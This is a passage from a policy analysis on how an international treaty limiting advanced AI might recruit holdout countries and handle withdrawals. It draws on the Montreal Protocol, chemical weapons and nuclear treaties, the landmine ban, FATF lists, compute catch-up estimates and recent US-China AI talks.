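In the example, each new member adds the same amount. That is roughly true of pollution, but not of a technology that one country could use to harm everyone, whatever the others do.

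Suppose ten countries could build a dangerous AI system, and each one outside the treaty has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The table compares this case with a pollution treaty among ten equal polluters.

| Countries outside | Share of the pollution benefit achieved | Chance of avoiding an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

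Once nine of the ten countries have joined, a pollution treaty has achieved most of its benefit, but the AI treaty still leaves an even chance that the last country will go ahead with development. If that country is certain to go ahead, the other nine have only gained time. They may still find that useful, since they can direct all their intelligence gathering and pressure at one country. But that country knows how much its signature is worth and can demand major concessions for it.

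Barrett's four members stay because each knows the others would stop restraining themselves if it left. That threat also fails here, because if the United States and China believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, they could hardly threaten to build it if India refused to sign. A threat to withhold chips is much more credible, because the members would want to keep chips away from an outsider anyway.

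An outsider that races ahead would suffer from the disaster too, though, so it isn't exactly free riding. If its leaders share the members' fears, they have a good reason to stop once everyone else has. Smallpox was similar. As long as the virus circulated in one country, all the others had to keep vaccinating, so richer countries helped pay for vaccination in poorer ones until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. But a government may well want superintelligence, whereas none wanted smallpox. The members have to rely on penalties and rewards to influence a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

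### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments soon required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

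The treaty couldn't take effect until it had at least eleven ratifiers, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption. It met this condition in time to start in January 1989.

Members then had to restrict trade with non-members. Under the amended rules in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), they had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, were to follow. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs and stop subsidising those exports. Negotiators had planned to cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them, including a lot of electronics. Experts found this impracticable and the members never adopted it, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

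A non-member is exempt from the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it keeps to the treaty's limits and has reported its data. Taiwan couldn't join, because it isn't a UN member, but it cut its CFCs anyway, partly to protect its exports. A member that rejects a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covers, so members face similar pressure to accept the new limits each time the treaty gets stricter.

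Poorer countries that used little CFC per person could delay the cuts by ten years, though they had to reach the same final limits as everyone else. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett.

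Membership grew quickly. The treaty began with 46 countries, including the main producers, and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The OECD had counted 163 ratifications by 1997. Dugoua (2021) reports that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

### Trade bans or cheap substitutes?

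Rich countries needed little pressure to join the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2011) attributes American support for this treaty and rejection of the Kyoto climate treaty to the apparent costs and benefits of each. In terms of the worked example, restraint cost a rich country less than the benefit it gained from its own action, so it had no incentive to free ride.

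Some large American manufacturers also helped. They were already patenting substitutes and, as Rabe (2026) describes, saw an advantage in a treaty that would speed up their use around the world. These firms could stop selling the old products and sell the substitutes instead.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped most of its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The treaty was partly responsible for the cheap substitutes that later made compliance easy.

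The trade bans probably mattered most to middle-income countries that could have made CFCs for themselves or for export. South Korea had planned to expand its production but joined in 1992, and observers usually give the trade bans much of the credit. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the results as evidence that, because of the trade restriction, early members caused others to join. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries opening up to trade ratified the later amendments faster. This is only a correlation, but it supports the same conclusion.

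According to Barrett, the threat of the bans was enough, so members never had to impose them. The threat was credible because banning CFC imports also kept a member's own factories from losing business to factories abroad. But *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled embargoes for fuel and climate and found that they could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much countries differed.

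It seems that rich countries joined the Montreal Protocol out of self-interest and because they had good substitutes for CFCs, that China and India joined in return for funding, and that the trade bans stopped CFC production from moving to non-members. The bans alone would probably not have made governments give up something they badly wanted. No one has a cheap substitute for frontier AI, although narrow systems might replace it for some uses.

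### Chemicals with two uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar trade ban to a military technology. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Since 1997 it has barred members from supplying non-members with anything on Schedule 1, which covers agents such as sarin and a few of their ingredients. Since April 2000 it has also barred them from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, apart from some dilute mixtures. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use to make inks and a weapons programme could turn into mustard gas. Companies can still export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, to non-members if the buyer's government certifies that they are for peaceful purposes.

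The Chemical Weapons Convention's bans on trading certain chemicals with non-members put pressure on the United States. American chemical companies warned the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it rejected the convention. That was only about 1% of the industry's foreign sales, but it led a powerful business lobby to argue for arms control. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Senators also had military and diplomatic reasons, so it is unclear whether the trade argument decided the vote.

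The convention has grown from 87 members to 193. Most of the newcomers had no chemical weapons and gave up little by joining, so their membership is little evidence of what the bans achieved. The holdouts are better evidence. Israel signed but never ratified, while Egypt, which links the issue to Israel's nuclear weapons, never signed. North Korea hasn't joined either. More than twenty years of restricted chemical trade has not persuaded these three, and Syria joined only when it faced air strikes. Losing part of one industry's imports apparently isn't enough to persuade a government that considers its security at stake.

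### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries even though it is not based on a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. It publishes recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers. The FATF and its regional partners review nearly every country, member or not, against these recommendations.

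Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" with a plan for fixing them. The worst cases, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, go on a "black list". The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks fear penalties from their own regulators, so they ask more questions about payments to listed countries, delay them or turn the business away.

A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Another study, based on records of messages between banks, found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism. Pakistan completed a long set of reforms to get off the grey list in 2022 after four years, and the United Arab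 Emirates got off in about two.

However, governments often pass the required laws without enforcing them well. The lists have also had little effect on Iran or North Korea, because sanctions had already cut both countries off from most of the banking system, which left the threat of exclusion with little force.

The members of an AI agreement could publish a similar list of countries that tolerate unregistered data centres. Cloud companies, insurers and banks would probably react before governments, as lenders did when they paused data-centre loans after the American remote-access rule of November 2026. The FATF's success suggests that a listed country needs a clear way off the list. Countries are less likely to reform if the members keep changing the conditions or use the list to settle other disputes.

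### What an AI agreement could offer

Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse. The way AI hardware is produced should make it easier to penalize countries that stay out. In the worked example, the treaty needed more than 50 members because each could impose only the same small penalty. With AI chips, a few particular countries could impose almost the whole penalty. The number of members would therefore be a poor entry condition. Montreal's two-thirds share would also be a poor one if it were measured in compute, because the United States could meet it alone with its estimated 72% of the world total. A condition of 80% would bring in China too.

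Most countries would also give up very little by joining. They have no AI company near the frontier, so they would mainly have to admit inspectors and turn away developers trying to relocate there. Reliable access to chips could easily be worth that. Offering this access is most useful for persuading countries that might host such developers, like Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and least useful against a country with large AI ambitions of its own.

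Most governments want chips, but members can't easily take them back. A country could join, fill its data centres and then stop following the rules. Cloud access is safer to offer because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but governments may value it less for that reason. The MIRI draft would also let non-parties rent chips in monitored data centres, which reduces the reward for joining.

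Access to the best models costs the provider even less and is just as easy to withdraw. It would be particularly valuable to a government that wanted help finding weaknesses in its own computer networks. But recipients could distil some of a model's abilities into their own models, and a promise of access has little value to anyone who can download a model nearly as good for free.

Governments also offer chips in exchange for other favours. In 2026 the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If a country can get chips by helping in a war, it has less reason to accept limits on AI to get them. The treaty's members would have to agree not to make such deals,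 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India suggests this would be difficult.

Outsiders may also see the treaty as a cartel. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions lack legitimacy if they enforce an unfair agreement. The Montreal Protocol addressed that objection by providing money, extra time to comply and the same final limits for everyone. An AI treaty could copy the money and the equal limits, but it could not give ten extra years to any country able to train a dangerous model. It could instead guarantee poorer countries a fixed amount of compute for permitted work, which would be easier to defend than asking them to trust the United States and China.

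### China's rival offer

China is already offering AI partnerships that come with no limits on development. On 16 July 2026 it signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly from the Global South. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 29 founders, including China, and eight countries that joined soon afterwards. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the founders. India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and all EU members are absent.

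The organisation will have a council and a secretariat, and any state can apply to join. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. It also promises to promote safe AI, but a cap on AI training is not among its stated priorities. Mchunu (2026), citing the foreign ministry, reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that China ratified the agreement in November.

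The specific promises are modest so far. Fortune (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning tool. If a hundred countries shared the training opportunities equally, each would get ten a year. Chinese companies' cheap and often freely downloadable models are probably a bigger attraction, but countries can use them without joining anything.

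China could undermine a treaty it hadn't joined by offering non-members replacements for the members' chips and services. Suppose that a country would lose 5 if it were cut off from those chips and services, and 2.5 if it joined, as in the worked example. The country would do better to join unless China could replace more than half of what it would lose by staying out. China can't do that with chips yet, because it doesn't make enough for its own companies, but it is much closer with models.

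American policy may be making the Chinese offer more attractive. In November 2026, Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going to five countries. Three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, had become founding members of China's organisation four months earlier. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, argues that the United States wants global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Governments that have just lost easy access to Nvidia chips may find that argument persuasive.

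A country can join China's organisation and still accept a limit on AI. If China itself accepted such a limit, it could offer its training, models and future chip exports only under the same rules as American chips. A country like Pakistan would then have no second supplier. Most of the organisation's members have little AI capability of their own, according to SESEC, so they would also have few alternatives.

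## What happens when states stay outside or leave

Every large arms treaty has important countries outside it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted more than fifty years without India, Pakistan or Israel, while the landmine ban recently lost five members in under two months. Comparing the two helps show which holdouts an AI agreement could tolerate.

### Nuclear weapons spread less than expected

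In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and nine have it today.

The NPT took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons. Israel probably had one by 1967, though it has never confirmed this. India tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks.

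More countries have given up nuclear weapons, or efforts to get them, than have kept them. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all explored or worked towards a bomb, then stopped. South Africa built six, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

The treaty alone doesn't explain why fewer states built nuclear weapons than predicted. Kennedy was describing what might happen without new agreements, and forecasters tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, including some that didn't much want one. The United States had also promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how many states those promises would have kept from building a bomb without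 a treaty. But the treaty gave hesitant governments some assurance, backed by inspections, that their neighbours were holding back too.

The three states that stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also armed against particular enemies. India was worried about China, Pakistan about India, and Israel about its Arab neighbours, so Brazil had no reason to copy any of them. The damage from their staying outside was mostly regional. Iraq and Syria, both enemies of Israel, ran secret nuclear programmes while they belonged to the treaty.

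### India's reward for staying out

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States had pushed for the exemption since 2005, partly because it wanted India as a partner against China. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, keeping the other eight closed to inspectors, and repeated a voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons.

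Supporters of the waiver said inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for weapons, and that India was getting a member's trading rights without giving up the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. China sold it more reactors anyway, saying that an older contract covered them.

Holding out hurt India, which waited 34 years after its first nuclear explosion for the waiver. But a government deciding whether to join an AI agreement could reasonably conclude that exporters eventually make exceptions for a country they need. Pakistan's experience supports that conclusion. The United States imposed sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests and lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

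### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the decision a day before the three months' notice ran out. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors.

The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

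The Security Council imposed sanctions, in Resolution 1718, only after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty. It supports the legal point, but North Korea has carried out five more tests since. Finke notes that many governments, including the United States, still don't recognise the withdrawal. Their refusal has made no practical difference.

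The other parties had three years and nine months between North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, but they failed to prevent the test. North Korea also kept everything it had built as a member, including the reactor that produced its plutonium. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by making a departing state give up its chips.

After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with most to fear, stayed in the treaty. American protection gave them an alternative to building their own nuclear weapons.

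### Landmines: a ban without the strongest armies

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it can remain dangerous for decades after a war. UN talks in the 1990s produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada bypassed those talks. In October 1996 its foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

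The Mine Ban Treaty still achieved a lot. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual survey by the campaign behind the treaty, reports that 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made them. The survey now lists 12 producers, all non-members, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

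The United States stayed outside the Mine Ban Treaty but mostly behaved like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country made no new antipersonnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. It transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This restraint was fairly easy for an army with many other weapons, and most of its allies had joined the ban. It was also easy to reverse, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the limits on where American forces may use mines.

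The landmine ban did much less to restrain governments that were fighting wars. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about twice the 2013 low, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. The figures also include victims of homemade mines, many laid by armed groups that no treaty binds directly.

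### Why five of Russia's neighbours left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April. All five governments cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to UN News (2025).

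| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These governments had watched Russian minefields stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012. It now plans to acquire a million, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026). Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone doesn't explain the decision to leave.

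Ukraine had an even stronger reason to leave, but under the treaty a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing country is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply. A clause that blocks withdrawal during a war may just lead a country to violate the treaty.

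The Mine Ban Treaty hasn't collapsed. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members, and only countries near Russia have left. Mine clearance also continues. Deminers destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

### Which holdouts a treaty can survive

| | Nuclear weapons | Landmines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important states outside | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | United States, Russia, China and about 30 others | Unknown |
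| Time to get the weapon after leaving | Years | Months | Perhaps months for a country with large data centres |
| Whom an outsider threatens | Mostly its enemies | People near the minefields | Possibly everyone |
| Result so far | One withdrawal, nine nuclear states | Five withdrawals, far fewer producers | None |

The number of countries that stay outside a treaty matters less than one might expect. The landmine ban kept gaining members for 25 years while more than thirty countries, including the three strongest military powers, stayed out. Most members had no reason to expect a war with any of those countries.

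Members left the landmine treaty when one particular outsider became a threat. The Baltic states left even though NATO protected them, while South Korea and Japan, which have American protection, stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is probably because a South Korean bomb would take years to build and would anger the United States, whereas mines are cheap and the departing governments thanked their allies for supporting the decision. A member of an AI agreement that already had large data centres would be more like the Baltic states, since it could resume training quickly if a rival stayed outside.

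The time an outsider needs to get the technology also matters, because members can use that time to negotiate or apply pressure. They had almost four years to do this with North Korea, but a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a frontier training run in four months.

AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how much harm a single state outside the agreement could do. India's nuclear weapons could do terrible harm, but the threat of retaliation gives India strong reasons not to use them. That threat doesn't prevent a developer from accidentally losing control of an AI system. Barnett thinks the members might manage a few uncooperative states with diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states had too many untracked chips.

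### How treaties let members leave

Governments usually want the right to withdraw before they accept a limit on something important. Most arms treaties have the "extraordinary events" clause that the MIRI draft copies, and each member decides for itself whether such events have happened. The notice period gives the other members time to react.

| Treaty | Notice | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 |
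| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months, longer in wartime | Five countries, 2025–2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan, 1936 |

Leaving a treaty is harder, but still possible, when it has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal if a fundamental change in circumstances has removed an essential basis for the agreement and transformed what the parties still have to do. For an AI treaty, Finke thinks the most likely change of this kind is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

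Outsiders have helped to end agreements between two great powers. When President Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia, he said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". When the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it blamed Russian violations, but President Trump also complained that China was free to build the same missiles. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would come under similar pressure if a third country started to catch up.

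Some treaties expire without any state withdrawing. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two countries used the one five-year extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Neither country had to announce a withdrawal or give a reason. American officials had wanted a successor to include China, which refused to negotiate.

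Finke found no treaty with criteria for ending it once its aim has been met, and proposes giving a new organisation five years to develop such criteria for AI. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would stop a limit from outlasting its purpose, but, as with New START, any important member could end the limit by refusing to extend it. If the number of chips needed for a given model fell to a third each year, a model that needed 50,000 chips at the start would need about 200 after five years, so letting the agreement expire would allow much more development than the parties had originally restrained.

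Finke proposes that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. This is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-member had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

The departing state may be the main danger. The United States and China already have the data centres, so either could start a frontier training run on the day its notice period ended. A longer notice period is therefore better for the other members. Scher and colleagues require 12 months and also mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. Each country could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, new chips could need regular approval from several governments, or important data centres could sit in third countries that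 would seize them if their owner left the agreement. These measures would make leaving much harder, but they would also make joining harder, since few governments would let a rival turn off their most valuable computers.

### Who could reach the frontier after China?

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped and no other country did, the next country would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They cite a 2025 comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

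One way to test the estimate is to compare computing power. On the trend described earlier, the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. Suppose the two leaders stop there. A third country with fewer chips could wait until better algorithms brought an equally capable model within its reach. With 20,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 50% utilisation, it would have:

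20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.5 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The country needs 6.5 times as much compute as that. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the country has to wait 1.7 years before it starts. The table also shows a slower fall of 1.7-fold each year, in case the agreement slows research.

| H100-equivalents available | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 1.7-fold a year |
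|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 20,000 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 50,000 | 10 months | 1.8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 months | 6 months |

France was close to the top row a year ago. Its leading developer, Mistral, used 3,000 Nvidia H200s to train Large 3, which was released in December 2025. India's government programme had about 38,000 chips of various types by late 2025, but they were spread among several providers.

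South Korea could move much faster. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to its government and largest companies over several years. If each chip were as powerful as a B200, a company that received 50,000 would have the equivalent of about 115,000 H100s and could match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months. The United Arab Emirates has money, electricity and very large data centres under construction, but it has fewer experienced researchers, and American companies were due to get most of the chips. Britain has the researchers, but many of the best work for Google DeepMind, which is American-owned.

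These comparisons leave out a lot. A laboratory needs computing for many experiments before its final training run, and its staff need to know what to try. Countries behind the frontier have learned much of this by studying the leaders' papers and models. That would become harder if the leaders stopped publishing. But any country can start from the strong Chinese models that are free to download. Researchers who lose their jobs under the agreement might move to countries outside it, and existing AI systems could do part of the research.

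A couple of years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a country with tens of thousands of chips and a competent laboratory. South Korea could need less time once its chips arrive, while France would have needed more with the hardware Mistral used in 2025. The estimate also depends heavily on the rate of progress. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, even 3,000 chips would be enough after 11 months.

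Reaching the 2026 frontier may not be enough to build something catastrophic. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as today's largest runs, every wait in the table would grow by about two years at the threefold rate and more than four years at the slower one. The members could lengthen these waits further by refusing to sell more chips, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If 18% of global capacity is outside the United States and China, as Epoch AI's figures imply, those countries have about three million H100-equivalents. American companies own many of them, but a host government could seize the buildings that house them.

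The countries best placed to catch up are mostly easy to pressure. South Korea, Britain and France are American allies, and the Emirates need American licences for their chips. Russia would be much harder to coerce because it has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, but sanctions have left it short of advanced chips. India worries Washington and Beijing less today, but it has the engineers, and it has stayed outside the NPT and been rewarded for it.

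If the limit is strict, many more countries could exceed it from outside the agreement. The 3,000 chips that Mistral used could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight days, and dozens of countries could rent or buy that many. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, members would have to watch only a handful of governments, at least until better algorithms let others reach the same abilities with less computing power.

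## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

All these estimates of how soon a third country could catch up assume that the United States and China have stopped, but the two countries haven't agreed even to slow down. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI, and that each government should be able to contact the other about AI incidents. An American official has also described an understanding on military AI, but the Chinese account of the same meeting doesn't include it.

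After a summit, each government usually publishes its own selective account, known as a readout. If the same sentence appears in both readouts, the two sides very probably agreed on it. A claim that appears in only one may describe a real agreement that the other side prefers not to publicize, or one side's wishful interpretation of what was said.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments held their first formal talks on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, shared project or rules.

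Afterwards, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But at the talks, Chinese officials had objected to the American restrictions on AI chips, and American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs takes this misuse to mean surveillance and disinformation.

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included officials who worked on AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's team, and the ministries that normally handle technology only supported it. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China also wanted the United Nations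 at the centre of AI governance, while the United States avoided even the words "rules" and "standards".

The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place. Neither side has fully explained why. The first round had produced little to build on, and the dispute over chips was getting worse. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in safety talks and dealt with China mostly over chip exports.

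Officials didn't hold formal talks on AI again until September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva meeting. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, it grew about fortyfold between the two meetings.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at the yearly Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. According to both the White House and China's official summary, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Geopolitechs notes, this was the first time American and Chinese leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not order a nuclear strike by itself.

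The Lima statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had promised more, to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out that decision. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could detect an incoming missile, work out where it was heading and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve or reject it.

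The promise was also easy to make, since neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can check whether either country keeps it, because nuclear command systems are highly secret. Still, the two governments agreed on it when relations between them were poor. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. That is possible, although the leaders' meeting may have mattered more.

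In 2024, each country also co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. These resolutions are recommendations and create no legal duties.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit two days earlier, but Geopolitechs noted that Washington still hadn't formally announced the dialogue. American confirmation came from television interviews.

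Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. According to the newsletter, he ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started more than two months late.

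Bessent's aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. An agreement to do this would leave American and Chinese laboratories free to train whatever they liked, but a serious one would have to restrict the publication of model weights. That would be awkward for China, because several of its leading companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. China's announcement in May gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

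### Washington, September 2026

Reuters reported on 4 September, according to the Chinese-language site Chinesepress, that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety risks and that Bessent would lead for the United States. The talks took place later that month, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "candid, in-depth and constructive". In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism but didn't say what the officials had discussed.

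Diplomats and security officials had run the talks in Geneva. Now the US Treasury led for the United States, and the commerce ministry spoke for China. Using trade negotiators has an advantage, because they meet often and both presidents care about the results. But these negotiators also bargain over tariffs and access to chips, so either government could trade away an AI safety measure for something else, or stop talking about AI because of a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans.

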